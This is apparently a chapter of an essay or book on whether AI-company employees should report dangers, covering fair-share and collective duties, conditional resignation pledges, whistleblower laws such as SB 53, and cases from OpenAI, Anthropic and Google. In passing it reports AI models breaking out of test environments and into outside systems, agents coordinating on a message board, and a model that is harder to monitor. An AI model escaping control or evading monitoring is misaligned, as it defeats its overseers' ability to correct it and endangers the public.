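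Others hold that each person owes only a fair share. The philosopher Liam Murphy defended the best-known version in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), arguing roughly that our duty to do good can't require more of us than it would if everyone else did their part. This is attractive for world poverty, since it seems unfair that generous people should have to give more because others give too little. An AI employee could say that she has argued for slower releases and signed public letters, and that her colleagues' silence doesn't oblige her to ruin herself.

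Dividing the duty into shares works badly for Hanna's logs, because nobody can send a tenth of a report. And suppose two children are drowning and the only other adult walks away. Hardly anyone thinks that a person who has saved one child has done their share and can go home, when saving the other would be just as easy.

However, colleagues can share the burden of reporting, even if the report itself can't be divided among them. If Hanna goes to the regulator, the other nine can confirm her account, contribute to her legal fees and help her find work if she loses her job. Fairness gives them a strong reason to help, because she is bearing a burden that fell on all ten. Their support would also make it harder for her to justify staying silent, because reporting would be less risky for her.

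On a third view, the duty belongs to the group, and its members must organise. *The nature and limits of the duty of rescue* takes this approach when several people could help. The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of strangers can be to blame for failing to organise when it is obvious that they should. Hanna's colleagues are far better placed to organise than strangers. They could choose whoever has the least to lose, or draw lots, giving each of them a one-in-ten chance of bearing the whole burden.

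A duty to organise could also go unmet, because all ten people may wait for someone else to call the meeting. This is the volunteer's dilemma again, but the volunteer gives up much less. If the burden of calling a meeting is a hundredth of what each person stands to gain, the formula gives ten self-interested people less than a 1 percent chance of never holding one.

The strict view seems right about the missing test, because one person can deal with it and there is little time. It is less plausible for the race between companies, which no employee can stop alone. The duty to organise fits that case better. An employee who has seriously tried to bring her colleagues together may have done her part even if they refuse, but waiting to be invited is not enough.

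### Promising to act if others do

Resigning alone may achieve little, but a conditional pledge would let 300 worried employees find out whether they would act together. Each would promise to resign, sign a public statement or refuse a certain kind of work, but only if an agreed number of others made the same promise.

For example, ten engineers might all be willing to sign a critical statement, but most only if enough others do. One would sign first. Two would each sign only if at least two others had, and the remaining seven need at least three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others, respectively. If they sign publicly one at a time, the list stops after the first engineer because nobody is willing to be second. If each instead privately tells someone they trust how many others they need, that person will see that everyone's condition is met if all ten sign together. The sociologist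 Mark Granovetter used thresholds like these in 1978 to explain how two crowds with almost the same opinions can behave very differently.

An employee may have good reason not to resign if doing so alone would achieve nothing, but that isn't a reason to refuse a pledge to resign only if enough colleagues do too. If she believes that 300 resignations would make people safer, and she could bear the loss, she needs some other reason for not joining. She would also learn much more about her colleagues' fears from hearing that 250 of them had joined than from seeing their faces in a meeting.

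It also offers some protection against the unilateralist's curse, because one badly mistaken person can't trigger the action. That protection is weaker if people join because their friends have, so the organisers should ask each employee to decide before showing her how many others have joined.

The pledge still has a free-rider problem, because if it needs 300 people and 1,000 are eligible, each can hope that 300 others will come forward. A higher threshold makes each promise matter more but is also harder to reach. Some people may not keep their promise if their shares are about to vest. Managers would know whom to watch if the list leaked, so someone outside the company should hold the names until the threshold is reached.

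An impossible threshold would also let people feel brave without risking anything. An engineer who promises to resign if 90 percent of the industry does will probably never have to. A serious pledge should have a threshold that its organisers think they can reach, and a date after which, if it hasn't been met, everyone who joined has to decide what to do without the pledge.

None of this suits a danger that one person can report. Hanna shouldn't spend two weeks collecting signatures while the release approaches, since the regulator needs only one set of logs.

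Before anyone skipped the test, though, Hanna could have asked her team to make a pledge. Grace notes that people can commit in advance by saying they aren't too worried about the smoke but will go outside if the alarm rings. Hanna's team could have agreed that if the company ever tried to release a model without a promised safety test, they would all refuse to work on the release. Colleagues who trusted the company could have joined too, because they would have expected never to have to keep the promise.

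## What speaking out costs, and what the law protects

If Hanna sends the test logs, she could lose her job, her shares and the goodwill of everyone who might hire her next, while the rescuer at the pond only ruins a pair of shoes. The more she stands to lose, the weaker her duty to act becomes. But how much she risks depends on contracts that her employer wrote and laws that legislators can change.

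### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in spring 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to handle AGI responsibly. That May, Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity.

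Kokotajlo refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says he had nearly $2 million at stake and couldn't know whether he would keep any of it.

OpenAI backed down within days of the Vox article. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to take back people's equity, and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

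Coxon gave up shares too, but he hadn't yet worked long enough to earn them. Taking back what someone has already earned is more like fining them for speaking. It also puts pressure on former employees, who would otherwise have much less to fear from the company. Those who signed the agreement had promised not to mention it, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how many had signed and kept their worries to themselves.

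Kokotajlo got help from reporters, who were interested because OpenAI was famous, but very little from the law. Someone leaving an obscure start-up on the same terms might have lost the money.

Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also asked staff to sign non-disparagement agreements that they weren't allowed to mention. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had put them in its standard severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had been removing the terms since June because it had decided they conflicted with its mission, and that it would not enforce the old ones against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. He also said the company regretted that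 some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could say they had signed.

Neel Nanda, who worked at Anthropic before joining Google DeepMind, disputed the word "unclear". He said his agreement had quite explicitly forbidden him to mention the agreement itself, though Anthropic had since released him. Anthropic didn't begin removing the terms until about two weeks after the Vox article, so it may have been reacting to OpenAI's embarrassment.

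Someone who turned down Anthropic's severance terms lost only the severance, a much smaller threat than losing years of earned equity. But a secret promise of silence misleads the public whatever the company pays for it. People who heard no complaints from Anthropic's former staff couldn't tell whether the staff had none or had promised not to voice them.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

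1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will provide an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let people raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
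4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the concern have failed.

The letter also argues that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried these employees weren't illegal. If an engineer thinks her company is about to train a model it can't control, she may not be able to name a law it is breaking, the way she could if it were a factory dumping mercury.

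A company could accept the first three principles without much trouble, but the fourth would require it to tolerate leaks. Hilton and colleagues limit this by saying that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, they should use it first. But an employee with a grievance and a company with a secret will often disagree about whether the process is adequate, so the principle needs a third party whom both can trust to decide.

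Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Nanda was the only current employee of any company to give his name.

### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In early January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after she took a leave of absence. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired*, she had spoken out against "adult mode", a plan to allow mature conversations in ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues say she had also raised concerns about child safety.

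OpenAI told her it was firing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. OpenAI says its decision was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have fired Beiermeister if she had supported adult mode. A dismissal within weeks of an objection looks suspicious, but part of her job was to object to risky products, so she would have objected to something shortly before almost any firing date. Either way, colleagues with their own worries may be discouraged from raising them, because they can't rule out that she lost her job for speaking up.

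### The three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October. All three worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI had given METR and another group, Redwood Research, access to internal records of the intrusion.

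Korbak and Balesni describe their dismissals differently. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. It gave no details and put nothing in writing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his post: "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

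In Wang's case, OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's inbox. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. The executive's messages then appeared in her inbox among her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

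The three also deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article reporting that a new OpenAI model was harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their work. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree not to build models that people can't monitor, and they say he discussed this effort with board members and senior executives.

OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). But it didn't say what information they had mishandled. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said only that its work requires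 "a high degree of trust".

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, summarises their letter and adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. Neither side had volunteered this. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns, and wanted answers by 13 November.

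Without the contents of the chats or the text of the rule, an outsider can't say whether the researchers did anything wrong. A company that lets outsiders see its records has a legitimate interest in knowing what else they receive, and it can't check a message that has deleted itself. But many security-conscious people routinely set their messages to disappear, and OpenAI had invited in the organisation Greenblatt worked for.

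The lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, see hypocrisy in the timing. Two days before the firings, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. Karl Koch runs a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the timing matters to anyone still working at OpenAI. By the researchers' account, OpenAI punished them for doing their jobs. OpenAI says they broke clear rules, but the researchers say it was still writing those rules during the investigation. Whichever account is right, a cautious employee might stop talking to evaluators.

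OpenAI could fix part of this problem, without conceding anything about the firings, by setting out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Korbak and colleagues asked it to do this, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

### What California protects

California's SB 53 is the first American law with whistleblower protections written for AI employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they may not make materially false statements about those risks.

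According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California already protected any employee who reported a breach of the law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 created new legal duties for AI companies, so employees are now also protected when they report breaches of those duties.

SB 53 then adds something for a smaller group, the "covered employees" who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a danger even if the company has broken no law, which goes some way towards meeting the complaint in the 2024 letter. But the danger must be specific and substantial, and it must come from a catastrophic risk. This means a risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of three ways:

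- A model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- A model carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision.
- A model escapes the control of its developer or user.

If Hanna's company is large enough and its published framework includes the biology test, skipping the test breaches SB 53. She can report the breach to California's attorney general without having to show that the model is dangerous. Her confidentiality agreement shouldn't stop her, because the law forbids a developer to make or enforce any contract that prevents a covered employee from making such a report (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025).

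A canteen cook at an AI company may have the same right, since any employee can report a breach. But if he works for a catering contractor, SB 53 doesn't protect him. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists removing contractors as one of the changes to the bill. Their exclusion matters much more for the contractors AI companies hire to attack their models and look for dangerous behaviour, since they may be the first to find it.

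The engineer whose company hid a break-in at a hospital is in a harder position. If nobody was hurt and the break-in doesn't suggest that something far worse is coming, the break-in may be neither a critical safety incident nor a catastrophic risk. She would then need to find another law that her company had broken. LawAI also points out that, under a literal reading of these definitions, a risk of 49 deaths is too small to report.

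SB 53 gives almost no protection to someone with Coxon's worry about the race. To be protected, she would have to identify a specific danger from one developer's activities, not just a general fear, and report it to an official or a superior. The law doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the public, even when the danger is imminent.

SB 53 also doesn't protect a researcher who takes a concern to METR. The 2024 letter had asked for a channel to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, but the law covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues. So even if OpenAI did fire Korbak for what he told METR, he probably couldn't challenge the firing under SB 53 on that ground alone.

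### What happens if the company retaliates

Sayidali and colleagues say that almost nobody could prove that OpenAI fired Beiermeister in retaliation. Companies rarely record that they fired someone for complaining, and a person who has worked anywhere for a few years has usually broken some rule.

SB 53 makes this easier for employees whose reports it covers. Suppose Hanna goes to the attorney general and the company fires her a month later, saying that she copied files onto a personal laptop. She must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor, even if it wasn't the main one. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway. That would be hard to prove if six colleagues had copied files and kept their jobs.

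She can also ask a court to block the dismissal while the case goes on. The judge must consider how the dismissal might frighten other employees as well as how it harms her.

The fines are much weaker. A company that breaks the state's whistleblower rules faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000, which a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in roughly every ten minutes. A lawsuit would be a stronger deterrent, but commentators disagree about what an employee could win. LawAI expects her to be entitled to damages, whereas Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* criticizes the law for not providing compensatory or punitive damages and predicts long, expensive litigation. The new section mentions only lawyers' fees and court orders, but it leaves employees free to use remedies in other laws, so a court will probably have to decide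 whether they can get damages.

It may also have to decide who counts as a "covered employee". The phrase could include everyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can cause a critical safety incident, or only a few people on the safety team. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" is too harsh for someone like Hanna, who has a documented breach, but about right for an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that breaks no law, because she can't find out whether she is protected until after she has spoken out.

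### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It originally had its own protections for employees, but legislators removed them, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Their removal matters less because New York's general whistleblower law already protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it threatens only one person. Under that law, people will also be able to report breaches of the RAISE Act's new duties. But engineers in San Francisco can't count on New York's law to protect their jobs.

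A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. It also covers contractors and relatives who might suffer retaliation, which would be useful in San Francisco, where spouses often both work in AI. It protects some people who go to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger to the public is imminent. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the EU's AI Act includes specific protections for whistleblowers, and that the EU has opened a secure channel for their reports. But an employee must be reporting a breach of EU law, and an American whose American employer fires her may find these rights hard to enforce.

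The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector whistleblowers. The federal statute that covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" applies only to government employees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give AI employees similar protection. They would need only a reasonable belief in the danger, and companies couldn't force them to take disputes to private arbitration.

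The bill was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it in August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A draft of a broader law, the Great American AI Act, includes its own version of these protections.

Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face intrusion to show what Grassley's bill would change. They imagine an OpenAI employee who had seen beforehand that the models might break out of their test environment and had warned a government body. It is unclear whether current law would have protected her, since she might have had no breach to report. Under the bill, she would only have needed to reasonably believe that the danger was substantial and specific.

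| Law or bill | Whom it protects | For reporting | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Any employee | A breach of any law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
| SB 53's added protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate |
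| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A manager or a public body |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody directly | Its new duties give people more breaches to report under the general law | As under the general law |
| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors and, against retaliation, relatives | A breach of EU law | The employer, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
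| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | AI employees, and contractors in the defence-bill version | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Managers and government officials |

Older laws may help where these don't. American securities law protects people who report that a company has misled investors. If Hanna's company had told shareholders that it tests every model, she might have a second way to report the missing test. She should ask a lawyer about this before she sends anything.

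### The companies' own policies

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after insiders complained that its confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI denied that it had meant to prevent reports to regulators. Transformer calls the policy general, with few specific guarantees. Reports go through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the complaint led to a lawsuit, so an employee could reasonably doubt that the team would handle her report impartially.

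Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, was preparing to publish its own policy in late 2025. Alphabet and Meta didn't answer when Transformer asked whether they would do the same. Koch wants companies to also publish figures on how many reports they receive and what happens to them. One AI company, which he declined to name, sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for more openness.

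SB 53 has since made some of this compulsory in California. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously, update them every month on the investigation, and share the reports with directors and senior officers each quarter. If a report accuses one of those people, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. But LawAI notes that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to work out who made a report, which would be easy if only four people knew about the problem.

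An internal channel also does nothing about a danger that the company has already decided to accept. Hanna's manager, head of safety and board all know that nobody ran the test, and telling them again anonymously wouldn't help. A good channel would have been much more useful to the OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, because they needed to get someone senior to understand what they had noticed.

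### Who owes insiders protection

Suppose Hanna would lose $800,000 in pay and shares if the company fired her for reporting a danger, and she thinks there is a 30 percent chance of that. On average, reporting would cost her $240,000. If a better law cut the chance to 10 percent and let her recover three-quarters of what she lost, the average would fall to $20,000. That is still a lot of money, but for a highly paid engineer it is getting close to an easy rescue, in which someone can prevent serious harm with little sacrifice.

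Legal protection therefore gives employees more duties as well as more rights. An engineer who could once say that speaking out would ruin her has a weaker excuse for staying silent if a court would probably give her job back. SB 53 requires companies to remind covered employees of their rights at work or in writing every year, so those employees can't easily claim ignorance.

It would be unfair to expect insiders to speak out without protecting them. California relies on them to enforce SB 53, because outsiders often can't tell whether a company has followed its own framework. If everyone in the state is safer because Hanna sent the logs, everyone should bear some of her loss, much as her nine colleagues should help with her legal fees, but it would take a legislature to arrange that.

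Companies have a further reason, since they create both the danger and most of the risk in reporting it. A company that punishes critics can't cite its employees' silence as evidence that nothing is wrong.

Executives worry that strong protection would make staff impossible to manage, or would let them give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. But SB 53 covers reports to officials and superiors, so it doesn't protect an employee who hands files to a rival. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work might also file a report to protect herself, but a company that kept honest records of the poor work could still dismiss her. A sincere employee who is wrong is a harder problem. The law protects her if she had reasonable cause for her belief, and it should, because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes will wait until they are certain, which may be too late.

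Even a good law may not protect an employee whose visa depends on her job, because if she is fired she could have to leave the country long before a court rules in her favour.

For now, speaking out is least risky for an employee in California who has proof that her company broke the law and takes it to the attorney general. It remains risky for a contractor who finds a dangerous flaw, an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that isn't illegal, or a researcher who confides in an outside evaluator. It is riskier still for anyone who stays in her job and tells the public that the whole industry is moving too fast.

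## What resignations and internal campaigns have achieved

An employee has no duty to risk her job on an objection that can't succeed, so she needs some idea of how often objections work. This is hard to judge because companies' reasons for changing their minds are mostly private. The number of people who read an objection is public for a resignation post, but it is a poor measure of influence. A memo that three people read can stop a release, while a post that reaches 100 million may not change any decision. Even when a company changes course after a protest, it may have been about to do so anyway.

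Alex Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind is a useful first case because its eventual aim was specific enough to make success or failure clear. Turner wanted Google to refuse a particular kind of military contract.

### Alex Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and most of what follows comes from the account he published after he left. In January 2026, officers of the US Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the department's agencies and looked for the most effective way to make the company stop.

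Turner decided against strikes and sit-ins. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject, and he doubted that it would care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit. AI companies depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so he thought he might need only ten of them, or even one. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had publicly criticised immigration enforcement. Dean suggested writing to the heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. Turner wrote to them and none replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch.

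In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic a few days to drop two limits in its contract, one on weapons that kill without human control and one on AI surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Turner expected Google to accept the same terms, and preventing that became his main goal.

Turner was at a Paris conference run by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Its founder, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. Russell told the audience that the association would try to poll its members on a statement supporting Anthropic if there was time. Turner says that the poll never happened and that neither Russell nor the association issued a statement in the two months before Google signed.

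Inside Google, Turner had more success. He posted about the ultimatum in a discussion channel and wrote privately to the people who reacted with a heart. Within a day or two, about 250 employees had signed a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal that crossed Anthropic's lines. In March, after Anthropic sued the Pentagon, Turner helped recruit signatories for a brief in which AI experts from rival companies told the court that Anthropic's concerns were legitimate. Dean signed it, as did eighteen people from Google DeepMind, eight of whom Turner says signed because of him.

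The New York Times then reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after its employees protested. The signatures on the brief added to their worry that Google might back out again. This is the best evidence that the campaign had an effect, though on Google's customer. There is no evidence that it made Google's own leaders hesitate.

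Meanwhile Turner was using his holidays to write a 25-page proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon instead of simply refusing. It set two standards:

- Google's AI would not choose and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement.
- It would not turn bulk data into profiles of people whom nobody was already investigating.

A seven-person body reporting to the chief scientist would review military contracts. It could only advise, but if Google overruled it, all of the company's AI staff would learn of it in a yearly report. Turner hoped this would make it harder to weaken the rules quietly.

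Dean didn't take up the idea of leading the review body when they met on 17 March. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to people on their teams, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Turner never received one.

In late April more than 600 employees, including Turner, signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified AI contracts. Turner thought this was the wrong limit but preferred it to no limit. Within days the press reported that Google had signed a contract letting the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto, and Turner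 regards "should not" as unenforceable.

Turner resigned with no job to go to. He knows of one other person who left over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android phone security.

### What Turner concludes about pledges

In 2018 Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind as an organisation signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that a signatory who still works at Google has three honest options: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say they no longer hold to it, or quit. Google is building the best AI it can for a military that wants such weapons, and has given up its power to refuse particular uses. To Turner, that looks very much like supporting the development of such weapons.

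Turner also thinks that keeping quiet makes future pledges less credible. If safety-minded people stay and say nothing when a company crosses the clearest line they ever drew, everyone who negotiates with them learns that the next line can be ignored. Hassabis argues for having a seat at the table, and Turner asks when that would ever secure a binding condition if it couldn't secure one in this contract. He wants to rely less on good people standing firm and more on rules and disclosure that still work when people give in.

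Hassabis defended Google's position in an interview, saying that companies need to work with governments because the world has become more dangerous and nobody can take the success of democratic values for granted. In his view Google's principles haven't changed, because the fundamental one was always that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner correctly points out that the 2018 principles also listed weapons and surveillance among the things Google would not pursue, and that Hassabis co-wrote the February 2025 announcement that removed them. Employees can hold the company to a rule against building weapons more easily than to a promise to weigh benefits and harms, which allows almost anything that managers sincerely believe is worthwhile.

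Google told staff that offering its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. In February 2026, however, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Turner gives Google credit for withdrawing, but notes that an ethics review can't assess a classified use that nobody tells Google about.

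Turner's account has the usual weaknesses of one participant's testimony, some of which he acknowledges. He won't quote private conversations without permission, and he tells readers to give less weight to what they can't check. The press independently reported the petition, the Pentagon's doubts and the terms of the contract, but not what Dean and Hassabis did in private. Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because if he had, the contract would probably contain something binding. But this assumes that a threat from Dean would have worked, which Turner's plan never got to test. Dean may have pushed hard and lost, and Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

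### Project Maven

Google had given way to its staff once before. In 2017 it began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 saying Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June the company told staff it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published the principles that Hassabis later helped to revise. A few months later it cited them when it dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

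The two protests differed in more than size. In 2018 the Maven contract was small by Google's standards and about to expire, so Google could leave by not renewing it, and nobody was threatening the company for leaving. In 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its refusal by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. The Pentagon had also given every AI contractor until July to accept similar terms, and OpenAI had signed within days of the ultimatum to Anthropic. Google's managers therefore had much more to fear from the government than in 2018, and perhaps less to fear from their staff. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences decided the outcome.

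Even the success was partial, because other companies took over Google's work on Maven and the Pentagon still got its software. That result would disappoint an employee who wanted to protect the people the drones were watching, but satisfy one who mainly wanted no part in the work. Pentagon officials were still citing the protest eight years later as a reason to be wary of Google.

### Two resignations in February

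Mrinank Sharma led a team at Anthropic that researched safeguards against misuse of its models. In his resignation letter of 9 February 2026, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and a set of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including inside the company, where people faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, but he gave no example. He planned to write and perhaps study poetry.

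Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI for two years, left the same week over a far more specific concern. OpenAI had just started testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for the New York Times, Hitzig said that people had confided their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs to the chatbot because they thought it had no agenda. She feared that advertising built on those confidences could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules, but worried that the company would come to depend on the revenue and then bend the rules. She didn't object to all advertising, and she suggested several alternatives, including independent oversight of how OpenAI used people's data.

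Sharma's letter drew about a million views in two days, according to Lichtenberg, and Hitzig's essay ran in a major newspaper. Neither appears to have changed a decision. OpenAI went ahead with its advertising, and Sharma hadn't asked Anthropic for anything it could grant or refuse.

The press started to treat the departures as a pattern. Tech Brew's *AI employee exits safety ethics* (2026) discussed them alongside a safety report from the same week, in which Anthropic found that its newest model had "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse", including help with chemical weapons. That report gave readers more to examine than Sharma's letter did, and employees had produced it as part of their normal work.

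Hitzig's case is the more discouraging of the two for anyone planning to resign. She explained what was wrong with one specific decision and offered ways to fix it, in a place where executives would certainly see it. But the company had already launched the test and had a strong financial reason to continue.

### What followed Coxon's post

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September attracted attention. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that his posts had 169 million views by 13 September. That is about 28 times as many as Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, received when he left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint. Coxon also appeared on a national political programme on 13 September (ABC News, *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026).

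Politicians responded faster than they had to any earlier resignation. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of models that people can't control. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. Later in September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, described in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). It has not become law. Sanders was already a critic of the industry, so he might well have introduced a bill without Coxon's resignation.

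Coxon's former boss, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", paddo reports. About four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow the development of new models, which The Jerusalem Post covered in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for slowing AI development to reduce risks*. In the essay, he committed to giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed and promised to do the same. At the end of the month, the heads of several AI companies signed a non-binding safety pledge with President Trump.

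Сизов (2026), in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*, credits Coxon's comments with starting a wider debate that included Amodei's plan, but the companies were already moving in that direction. Amodei had signed the July letter asking for tools to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their tests over the summer after their models broke into outside systems, and MPR News notes that Anthropic had recently said it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. In a reply quoted in Manton Reece's blog post, also called *Pacing the Frontier*, Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks".

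So Coxon might have caused Amodei's essay, brought it forward by a month, or had no effect on it. Drafts dated before 8 September would help settle this, if Anthropic has any and chooses to release them. A partial effect seems most likely, because an executive who already wants to slow down can do so more easily when 100 million people have just heard the argument for it and several of his own researchers have publicly agreed. The post is much less likely to have changed the mind of anyone who wanted to speed up.

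The commitments are also only promises. Coxon had asked researchers to call for different conditions, and Paddo observes that Amodei agreed with Coxon and then published a plan to keep building. A company could keep every promise made that month and still train a more capable model each quarter.

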